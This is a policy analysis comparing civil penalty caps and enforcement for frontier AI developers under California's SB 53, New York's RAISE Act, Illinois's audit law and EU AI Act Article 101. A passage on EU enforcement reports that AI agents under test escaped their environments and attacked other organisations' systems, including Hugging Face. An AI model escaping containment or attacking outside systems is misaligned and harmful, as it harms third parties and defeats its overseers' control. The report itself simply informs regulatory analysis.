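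A developer cannot leave out of its framework whatever it would rather not promise. The act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. A framework that omitted one would not comply. The developer must also publish the framework where journalists, customers and rivals can read it. The working group expected this to improve safety practices, because deviations from good practice would be easy to see.

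The list is better at preventing omissions than vague answers. A court would have to decide whether one sentence about "appropriate external testing" describes how a developer approaches the subject, because the act doesn't specify how much detail is required. Publicity does more to discourage vague answers. The transparency report for each model must summarise the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, so even a developer that promises little in its framework has to disclose what it did. However, the working group assumed that third parties would verify the disclosures, which the act doesn't require.

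A developer can also change its framework instead of breaking it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not settle whether a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public a month later. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with the framework it has published, since the act requires it to follow and publish the same document.

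The low cap limits deterrence, but it also gives a company little reason to make its safety policy vague to avoid a $1 million penalty. The company may worry more about private plaintiffs using a broken promise against it in court. Most frontier developers needed a written policy anyway. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, nearly all of them except Meta had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires safety frameworks but not their publication in full.

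*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists how much detail to expect in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the act. If the state accepts vague frameworks in the first years, it will find it harder to argue later that they were never compliant.

### A law for gathering evidence

Supporters defend SB 53 as a way to find out how dangerous frontier models are and which precautions work. Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence that legislators can use in later laws. Their sympathy for the approach is unsurprising, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that first proposed it. He has since joined Anthropic.

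Woodside calls this "evidence-generating policy". *SB 53* (2025), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, quotes a letter in which the bill's sponsors argued that companies were managing these risks without having to tell the public how or to report serious incidents. The sponsors also thought the new duties were minimal compared with what the companies already did voluntarily.

If the penalty is meant to get developers to disclose information, it only has to make disclosing cost less than withholding. For routine documents it probably does. Suppose a developer could save $100,000 by not writing a transparency report and thinks there is a one in five chance of a penalty. If the court would order the $1 million maximum, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the developer should write the report. But if honestly reporting a failed test would delay a launch and lose the company $40 million in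 sales, concealing the result could be worth the risk even if it involved several violations. The penalty is therefore least effective when a developer has the most to hide, which is often the information a regulator most needs.

Critics think legislators gave up too much. Besides the size of the penalty, they object to the concessions on audits, the narrower duty to report incidents and the reduced protection for whistleblowers, all of which affect whether the state learns of a violation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another on AI safety. Newsom had set a higher standard when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

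Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, disagreed with parts of the final text but saw some value in even a small fine. She told Winshell that technology companies are "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty.

Critics of SB 53's whistleblower protections are only partly right. The new chapter covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. But these employees can report any violation of the transparency rules, including a skipped safeguard, whether or not anyone has been hurt, contrary to a San Francisco Public Press report that the chapter offers no protection before harm occurs. The act also preserves other employees' right to report such violations under California's general whistleblower law. Protection is narrower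 for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. It applies only to employees covered by the new chapter, and the danger must be specific, substantial and catastrophic.

Employees may be the attorney general's best source of information. Outsiders can see that a report is missing, but they usually cannot tell whether a developer ran a test or let its staff skip it. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, and it does not let the state inspect the redacted passages, a power SB 1047 would have granted.

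Investigations also cost money. The California Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to implement the bill, and said it could not do so without extra funding. That estimate appears to include reviewing incident reports, which the final act assigns to the Office of Emergency Services, so enforcement alone may cost less. Even so, a single lawsuit over whether a developer followed a vaguely worded framework could cost the state more than the $1 million it might win for one violation.

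## Why did New York cut its penalties tenfold, and what did Illinois choose?

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stricter bill than SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The New York bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to lower the caps to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois adopted the same lower caps in July 2026, in a law that requires more of developers.

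### From a share of compute cost to a fixed sum

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Its first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) of 27 March, capped penalties at 5% of compute cost for a first violation and 15% for any later one. These rates were half of SB 1047's, but they applied to the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, whereas SB 1047 would have used the cost of a single model. A developer that had trained three models for $694 million each would have faced a cap of $104 million for a first violation and $312 million for a later one.

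The developer would have reported this total to the attorney general each year, using its own reasonable assessment of market prices. That would have spared the court a calculation but given developers a reason to underestimate prices.

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed in June replaced the percentages with $10 million and $30 million (section 1422). These sums are 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the caps rose for developers that had spent less than that on training compute and fell for those that had spent more. For the developer with three models, the first-violation cap fell about tenfold, from $104 million to $10 million, before Hochul proposed any changes.

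The fixed sums are also 10% and 30% of $100 million, the total compute spending above which a company counted as a "large developer". SB 1047 used the same percentages, and the New York sponsors may have applied them to that threshold. This is a guess, because their bill doesn't explain its figures.

The June caps applied to a breach of any duty in the bill's main section. A large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, review it every year, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through serious crimes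 that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included most uses by the developer itself, so the ban could have applied to a model used only inside the company.

The June bill, unlike the final text of SB 1047, allowed a penalty before any harm or imminent threat. The attorney general could have sued as soon as a developer released a dangerous model, and could have asked for an injunction as well as a penalty. The injunction would probably have hurt a large company more. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $10 million in under five hours, but an order to withdraw its main model could cost it months of sales.

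To get the bill this far, the sponsors had also given up three provisions of the March draft by June. The draft had required annual independent audits, protected whistleblowers (with up to $10,000 for each employee who suffered retaliation), and let courts hold affiliates liable when a company had structured itself to avoid paying.

### The governor's rewrite

New York governors have unusual influence over bills that have already passed. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that legislators traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it, so she can wait until the end of the year on a controversial one. She can then offer to sign if legislators agree to a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that changes the first one. If they refuse, she may veto the bill.

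On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its entire text replaced by wording almost identical to that of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her proposal dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models. It also capped penalties at $1 million for any violation, first or repeated, according to two people who had read it, cited in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and that a veto looked likely if this was Hochul's last offer.

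Hochul and legislators reached a deal within ten days. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what legislators recovered: a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, in place of SB 53's 15 days; a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle each risk; and a new state office to oversee the law. The sponsors also counted the $3 million cap as a gain, presenting it in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) as an increase over California's penalties. The cap was three times what Hochul had offered for a repeated violation and a tenth of what the legislature had passed. Legislators did not recover the deployment ban or the compute-based test for large developers.

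The bill Hochul signed on 19 December still contained the old caps, because the new ones depended on the chapter amendment, which New York enacted in 2026. Section 1427 of New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the caps at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. These caps apply only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold.

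The public reasons for the rewrite were mostly about consistency between states. Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She described the changes as "certain clarifications" in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Julie Samuels, head of the industry group Tech:NYC, told City & State that a framework like California's would in effect create a national standard. Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a step away from patchwork policy in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

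Consistency is a good reason for two states to impose the same duties, since a developer can then write one set of documents for both, but it is a weak reason to set the same penalties. A company that complies in both states pays no penalties, so a $10 million cap in New York would not have increased its paperwork.

Critics suspected political pressure. Lapowsky reported that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of the rewrite, Leading the Future, a political fund financed by the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the fund had scared Hochul. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent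 of the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her.

Money also came from the other side, through a Bores fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign $250,000. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no impact on government decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal did not reflect those preferences. This is evidence of heavy lobbying and of a result that much of the industry wanted, but it doesn't show that the lobbying caused the result.

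A simpler explanation for the number is that Hochul's office copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, including its $1 million cap. If so, the figure dates from the late changes to California's bill. Legislators in Albany then bargained up from $1 million. They had little leverage, because the alternative was probably a veto and no penalty at all.

### Lighter duties or a lower price?

A single cap for many kinds of breach has to be large enough for the worst of them. The chapter amendment removed the worst kind of breach, which is a reasonable argument for a lower cap, but it also cut the maximum penalty for breaches that hardly changed. The table compares the caps on a first violation by a developer that counts as large under both versions.

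| Breach | June 2025 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million | No penalty |
| Failing to keep test records that outsiders could replicate | $10 million | No penalty |
| Failing to report a theft of model weights that raises the risk of critical harm but has hurt nobody | $10 million | No penalty |
| Failing to publish a safety plan | $10 million | $1 million |
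| Lying about compliance in a required document | $10 million | $1 million |
| Releasing a model without a transparency report | No penalty | $1 million |
| Failing to send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No penalty | $1 million |

The amendment lightened the duties in the first three rows, lowered the penalties for much the same breach in the next two, and added the duties in the last two, which came from SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the earlier bill required no transparency reports, and its safety protocol was less prescriptive about governance than the new framework.

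"No penalty" also holds only if the developer has kept its own promises. If its framework rules out releasing a model above some level of danger and it releases one anyway, it can owe up to $1 million for a first violation. The June bill would have punished nearly the same conduct with up to $10 million, except that the developer now chooses the level. The expected harm from such a release is the same under either text, so by Polinsky and Shavell's formula the fine should be the same too, and lighter duties cannot explain this part of the cut.

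The developer from the earlier examples would save $2 million by skipping an assessment and face a one-in-five chance of a penalty. Under the June bill, its expected penalty would have been $2 million for a first violation, equal to the saving, and $6 million for a later one. Under the amended act, if it had promised the assessment in its framework, the expected penalties are $200,000 and $600,000, so it would skip the assessment in both cases.

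Developers that spend heavily on training but have little revenue gained the most from the rewrite. One with $1 billion of training compute and $400 million in revenue would have faced the full June caps. Now, as under SB 53, its revenue is too low for the penalties to apply. The rewrite also dropped a clause on distillation, in which a company uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to Lapowsky, the clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

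### The amended clause beside SB 53's

New York's clause penalizes the same four failures as the clause in SB 53. In both states the attorney general sues, the court sets the amount based on the severity of the violation, and private citizens cannot sue under either act. Neither clause provides for an injunction.

The main difference between New York's and California's penalty amounts is New York's $3 million cap for each subsequent violation. The Future of Privacy Forum calls New York's penalties slightly higher than California's, which is fair for one or two violations. For five violations, the maximum is $13 million in New York and $5 million in California. A court would have to count five violations in New York, or eleven in California, before the total could exceed the $10 million needed to deter the developer with the $2 million assessment.

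This assumes that "subsequent", which the act doesn't define, covers the second violation in a single lawsuit. A developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has found an earlier one, as the sponsors' phrase "repeat violations" suggests. On that reading, five violations in a first lawsuit would carry a maximum of $5 million, as in California.

Under the amended act, a court would probably conclude that the larger penalties in section 1427 do not accumulate daily, a question SB 53 leaves open. The legislature wrote "for each day" in the section on disclosure statements but not in section 1427. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the new office, naming their owners and contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file or fail to correct false information. A developer that ignored the filing rule for a year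 would owe $365,000 in daily fines, plus any unpaid fees. The attorney general might also treat the missing statement as a missing document and ask for up to $1 million more.

The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and can impose the daily fines itself after a hearing. It receives incident reports and must consider passing them to the attorney general. It can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, which might widen the range of conduct punishable under section 1427 without a new statute. Large developers fund the office through fees, which partly solves the funding problem that California's Department of Justice complained of. However, the fees may not cover the attorney general's lawsuits.

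Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act has no whistleblower protections, so in this respect New York is less likely than California to catch violations. The law firm also calls the two states' required frameworks identical. They cover the same topics, but California asks how a developer "approaches" them, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer will probably publish one framework for both states. If New York's wording pushes it to make more precise promises, California's attorney general can enforce those promises too.

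The RAISE Act's penalties start on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53's. From then on, a developer can be penalized twice for one omission, because New York's penalties come on top of those under other laws. Lapowsky judged that a copy of SB 53 would be largely redundant, except that it would let a second attorney general punish violators. This could matter if one state lacks the money or the will to sue.

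### Illinois adds an audit and keeps the caps

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

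Section 25 of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps the penalty at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Daily Herald reported the cap as $3 million per violation, which is true only after the first. The section covers the same four failures as California and New York, plus a fifth, not having a third party do the required audit. Only the attorney general can sue, and the money goes into a fund connected with that office, which may make a lawsuit easier to justify.

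A large frontier developer must commission an annual audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report any material deviation from the act's requirements on frameworks, documents and public statements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that hired an auditor it partly owned would not meet the audit requirement, so it could owe the same penalty as one that hired nobody. Unlike SB 1047, the section doesn't penalise auditors.

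The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. So during 2027 Illinois can penalise missing transparency reports, false statements and unreported incidents, but probably not failures to follow a framework. A developer that released a model in all three states that year without a transparency report could owe up to $3 million in total if it was a first violation in each state, or up to $7 million if it had broken all three laws before.

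Illinois also borrowed from both earlier laws. Its law has New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and $1,000 daily fine for missing disclosure statements, along with whistleblower protections like California's. Incident reports go directly to the attorney general as well as to the state's emergency management agency. Dunne (2026), in a commentary for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits.

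Illinois added an audit requirement, the most demanding duty in any of the three laws, but kept New York's penalty caps. This casts doubt on the idea that New York's penalties fell because its duties became lighter. Legislators did negotiate over the audit, and according to the Daily Herald, amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. Illinois most likely copied the caps from New York, as Hochul had copied California's.

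An audit can make a small penalty more effective by making the state more likely to learn of a breach. Suppose an audit raised the chance of a penalty for skipping the $2 million assessment from one in five to four in five. The expected penalty for a subsequent violation would rise from $600,000 to $2.4 million, enough to deter the developer. For a first violation it would be $800,000, still too little.

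The developer could also skip the audit. The attorney general would easily notice that no report had appeared on the company's website, so a penalty would be likely. But the maximum would be $1 million the first time and $3 million in each later year, or $13 million over five years. The duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report, so skipping the audit would not add a second violation for not publishing one. A developer that stood to lose $40 million in sales if an auditor exposed a broken promise would save money by paying the penalties, unless the missing audit led the attorney general to investigate and find the broken promise.

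## How much can the EU fine a provider of general-purpose AI models?

Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets a much higher ceiling than the state laws do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many systems. This definition covers smaller models than the state laws do, but the Act's main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

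### Where the percentage takes over

Three percent of turnover is higher than €15 million once a provider's turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with turnover of €50 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The same €15 million limit applies to a laboratory with a powerful model and no customers. Neither the start-up nor the laboratory would owe a civil penalty under SB 53.

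For a provider with annual turnover above €500 million, the ceiling equals about eleven days of the previous year's turnover. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the breach or the one before the fine, which matters for a fast-growing company. In competition cases, the Commission uses the year before its decision. If it does the same here, the ceiling for a developer whose turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation would rise from €150 million to €600 million.

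The article also leaves open whether several breaches share one ceiling. It doesn't use the phrase "per violation", and nothing in it suggests that each day of a breach counts separately, since it treats duration as a reason for a larger fine. But the Commission could probably issue separate decisions for separate breaches, each with its own fine, as it did with Google in July 2026 under another law.

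### Four grounds for a fine

The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page allows a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested, such as an order to reduce a risk or withdraw a model; or
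- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

For every provider, the "relevant provisions" include duties to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show at least negligence, so a provider that broke a rule despite taking proper care should owe nothing. California's attorney general, by contrast, doesn't have to prove fault to win a penalty against a developer for failing to follow its safety framework.

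The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds, so a company that gives the Commission a misleading answer about a safety test can, in principle, be fined as much as one that skipped the test. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million.

Providers also have a broad duty to give access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. None of the US state laws described so far grants comparable powers.

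### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be appropriate as well as "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The article doesn't mention the provider's gain or the chance of getting caught, the two quantities that determine whether a fine deters in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The Commission could consider them under "dissuasive", but it doesn't have to publish a calculation based on them.

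The Commission must also take into account any commitments that the provider made under a code of practice or offered during an investigation. The article doesn't specify whether these commitments raise or lower the fine. A provider would expect a smaller fine if it kept its commitments but still broke the law. If it signed the code and ignored it, the Commission could use the signature against it as evidence that it knew what was expected. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may comply with the Act by other means.

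*EU AI Act unpacked #11*, by the law firm Freshfields, points out that these criteria are less detailed than those for fines on AI systems, which makes the amounts harder to predict. The criteria for AI systems, in Article 99, include the financial benefit from the infringement, the company's cooperation and whether it reported the breach itself. Leaving out self-reporting seems a mistake for a law that depends on companies to report incidents, although the Commission could still treat it as relevant to proportionality.

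### The 7% ceiling and the question of group turnover

Article 99 sets the AI Act's highest ceiling, 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, for practices that the Act bans, whatever kind of AI a company uses for them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent began on 2 December 2026, with this ceiling. A model provider that skips a safety evaluation faces the 3% ceiling in Article 101.

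Article 99, in the version given in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 99 AI Act*, also has two lower tiers. Companies that breach most duties on AI systems can owe up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and those that mislead national authorities can owe up to 1% or €7.5 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling in each tier is the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 makes no such exception. A start-up with turnover of €20 million could therefore owe at most €600,000 for breaking a rule on AI systems in the 3% tier, but up to €15 million for breaking a rule on models.

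One company can come under both articles, for instance if it trains a model and sells a chatbot that runs on it.

It is less certain than most summaries suggest that "turnover" means the turnover of the whole corporate group. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can cover a parent company and its subsidiaries together. Article 101 refers only to "providers" and "their" turnover, but Freshfields reads both articles as meaning group turnover. That reading fits the requirement that fines be dissuasive, because otherwise a conglomerate could limit its maximum fine to €15 million by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. A company contesting a fine would argue that legislators could have written "undertaking" in Article 101, as they did in Article 99, but didn't. The EU courts have not yet settled the question.

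The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, appears not to have changed Article 101. The Commission's consolidated text labels the passages that the Omnibus added or changed, and Article 101 has no label.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission can ask for information, test a model and request changes before it opens formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file in full, on condition that they don't show it to their client.

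The Commission has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose a fine. Each information request or other step in the investigation restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten. Time while a case is before the EU courts does not count.

A provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount and so can cancel, reduce or increase it. The possibility of an increase gives a provider some reason not to appeal merely to delay payment. Appeals can last for years. The Commission fined Google €4.343 billion in 2018 for restrictions on makers of Android phones. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, cut the fine by 5% to €4.125 billion in 2022, and the higher court dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros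 over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

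The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

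The questions on safety followed a summer in which AI agents being tested at several developers broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

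Several outlets, including Euronews in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), call this an investigation. That is accurate in the ordinary sense, but Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission had not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that information requests always come first and that it is "also possible" to start investigations. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no preliminary findings and no fine under Article 101.

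Any case over the summer's incidents would begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models that are on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This view has some appeal, since a model that breaks into a company's servers affects that company whether or not it is on sale. But a court might find it odd that a developer's duties to assess and reduce risk begin only after its precautions have failed.

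The Commission can partly avoid this problem by questioning both companies about the other models they have on the market. It could fine either company for a misleading answer, even if the court decided that the Act didn't cover the incident.

Outsiders may also help the Commission find breaches. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on a provider's model. These businesses have a statutory right to complain. They see the provider's technical documentation and would notice if it was missing, but they are unlikely to know whether the provider skipped an internal test.

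### What the Commission has fined other technology companies

No fines have been imposed under Article 101 yet, so the best guide to their likely size is how EU authorities have applied similar laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms to protect competition, caps fines at 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, as Outlook India's *Power Play* explains. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large platforms to limit illegal content and other risks, caps them at 6%. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national regulators enforce, allows fines of up to 4% or €20 million for the most serious breaches.

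| Company | Law | Year of fine | Fine | Approximate share of group turnover | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | DMA | 2025 | €500 million | 0.15% | 10% |
| Meta | DMA | 2025 | €200 million | 0.14% | 10% |
| Google (two fines) | DMA | 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% | 10% |
| X | DSA | 2025 | €120 million | Turnover not published | 6% |
| Temu | DSA | 2026 | €200 million | 0.4% | 6% |
| AliExpress | DSA | 2026 | €550 million | 0.5% | 6% |
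| Meta | GDPR | 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 4% |

The shares are rough, because they depend on exchange rates and on which year's accounts the regulator uses. They are based on annual revenue of about $391 billion for Apple, $400 billion for Google's parent Alphabet and $140 billion for AliExpress's owner Alibaba. Meta's are based on revenue of $165 billion in the year before the DMA fine and $117 billion in the year before the GDPR fine. Temu's is based on the website Moedani's figure of about $55 billion for the 2025 revenue of Temu's owner, PDD.

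Every DMA or DSA fine whose share of turnover is known was less than a tenth of the maximum. The GDPR fine, which Ireland's regulator imposed for sending Europeans' data to the United States, was about a quarter of the maximum. X's €120 million DSA fine could have been closer to the maximum. It would be the full 6% if the Commission counted a turnover of €2 billion, and 4% if it counted €3 billion. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the infringements.

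The Commission has imposed much higher fines in older competition cases. Its original Android fine was about 4.5% of Alphabet's revenue in the preceding year, and the ceiling was 10%. That case concerned several years of conduct in a market where Google was dominant, and the Commission had decades of experience with the law it was applying. The DMA and DSA are new, and a cautious regulator might start with modest fines that are more likely to survive an appeal.

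A fine that is a small share of group turnover is not necessarily lenient. The AliExpress fine is small relative to Alibaba's turnover, but AliExpress accounts for only part of that turnover. If an AI laboratory sells little besides access to its models, nearly all its turnover comes from the business being fined, so the Commission might set a fine closer to the ceiling.

If the Commission instead imposed the same fraction of the maximum fine as in the DMA and DSA cases with known shares, a developer with turnover of €20 billion would owe between roughly €8 million and €45 million, rather than €600 million. Most fines in that range would be enough to deter the developer that saves $2 million by skipping an assessment and faces a one-in-five chance of a penalty. They would do little to deter a developer that conceals a failed test to protect €40 million in sales. With the same one-in-five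 chance, its expected penalty would be at most €9 million, compared with €120 million if the Commission imposed the maximum.

The Commission has also imposed few fines, and slowly. It opened its DMA investigation of Google in March 2024 and fined the company 28 months later. Its proceedings against X took almost two years. If AI Act cases last as long, one that opens in early 2027 will end around 2029, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

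Under the DSA, the Commission has reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call it too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions must survive court challenges and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. It closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes, then announced preliminary findings against Meta in another case the same week. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts Meta's 2025 revenue above $200 billion, so the 6% ceiling in that case is more than $12 billion. Judging by the fines so far, any fine would probably be far lower.

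The Commission may also hold back for political reasons. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the US administration's strong opposition to DMA enforcement and mentions earlier reports suggesting that the Commission had delayed the Google decision out of concern about President Trump's reaction. EU officials denied that trade tensions affected the timing. Most of the companies that could owe large fines under Article 101 are also American, so the same pressure is likely.

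### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission pointed to these powers in September but said it would use them only in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities to test the most advanced models.

A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose revenue equal to the maximum fine after about eight weeks without EU sales. It would lose less profit than revenue, since it would save the cost of running the model for those customers, but some of them would switch permanently to a rival. A withdrawal also continues to cost the developer money until it fixes the problem, whereas it can keep selling after a fine.

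This matters more under the AI Act than under the DMA, because Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Commission no clear way to charge a company for each day of delay. The DMA lets the Commission impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its list of factors, but the paragraph granting the power to punish covers only fines, and the article sets no daily rate.

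Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer about to launch a model could therefore lose the launch, which is often what it hoped to protect by cutting corners.

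The power to withdraw a model from the EU market has practical limits. European hospitals, banks and software companies that had built on the model would lose access to it, and they would press the Commission not to act. If the developer had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the model. Withdrawal would also not affect a model that the developer uses only in its own laboratory in California, including one that has escaped from a test.

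## How do the maximum penalties compare with developers' revenues?

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it equals 78 seconds. The EU's maximum fine is a percentage of revenue, so it equals about eleven days of revenue for both companies.

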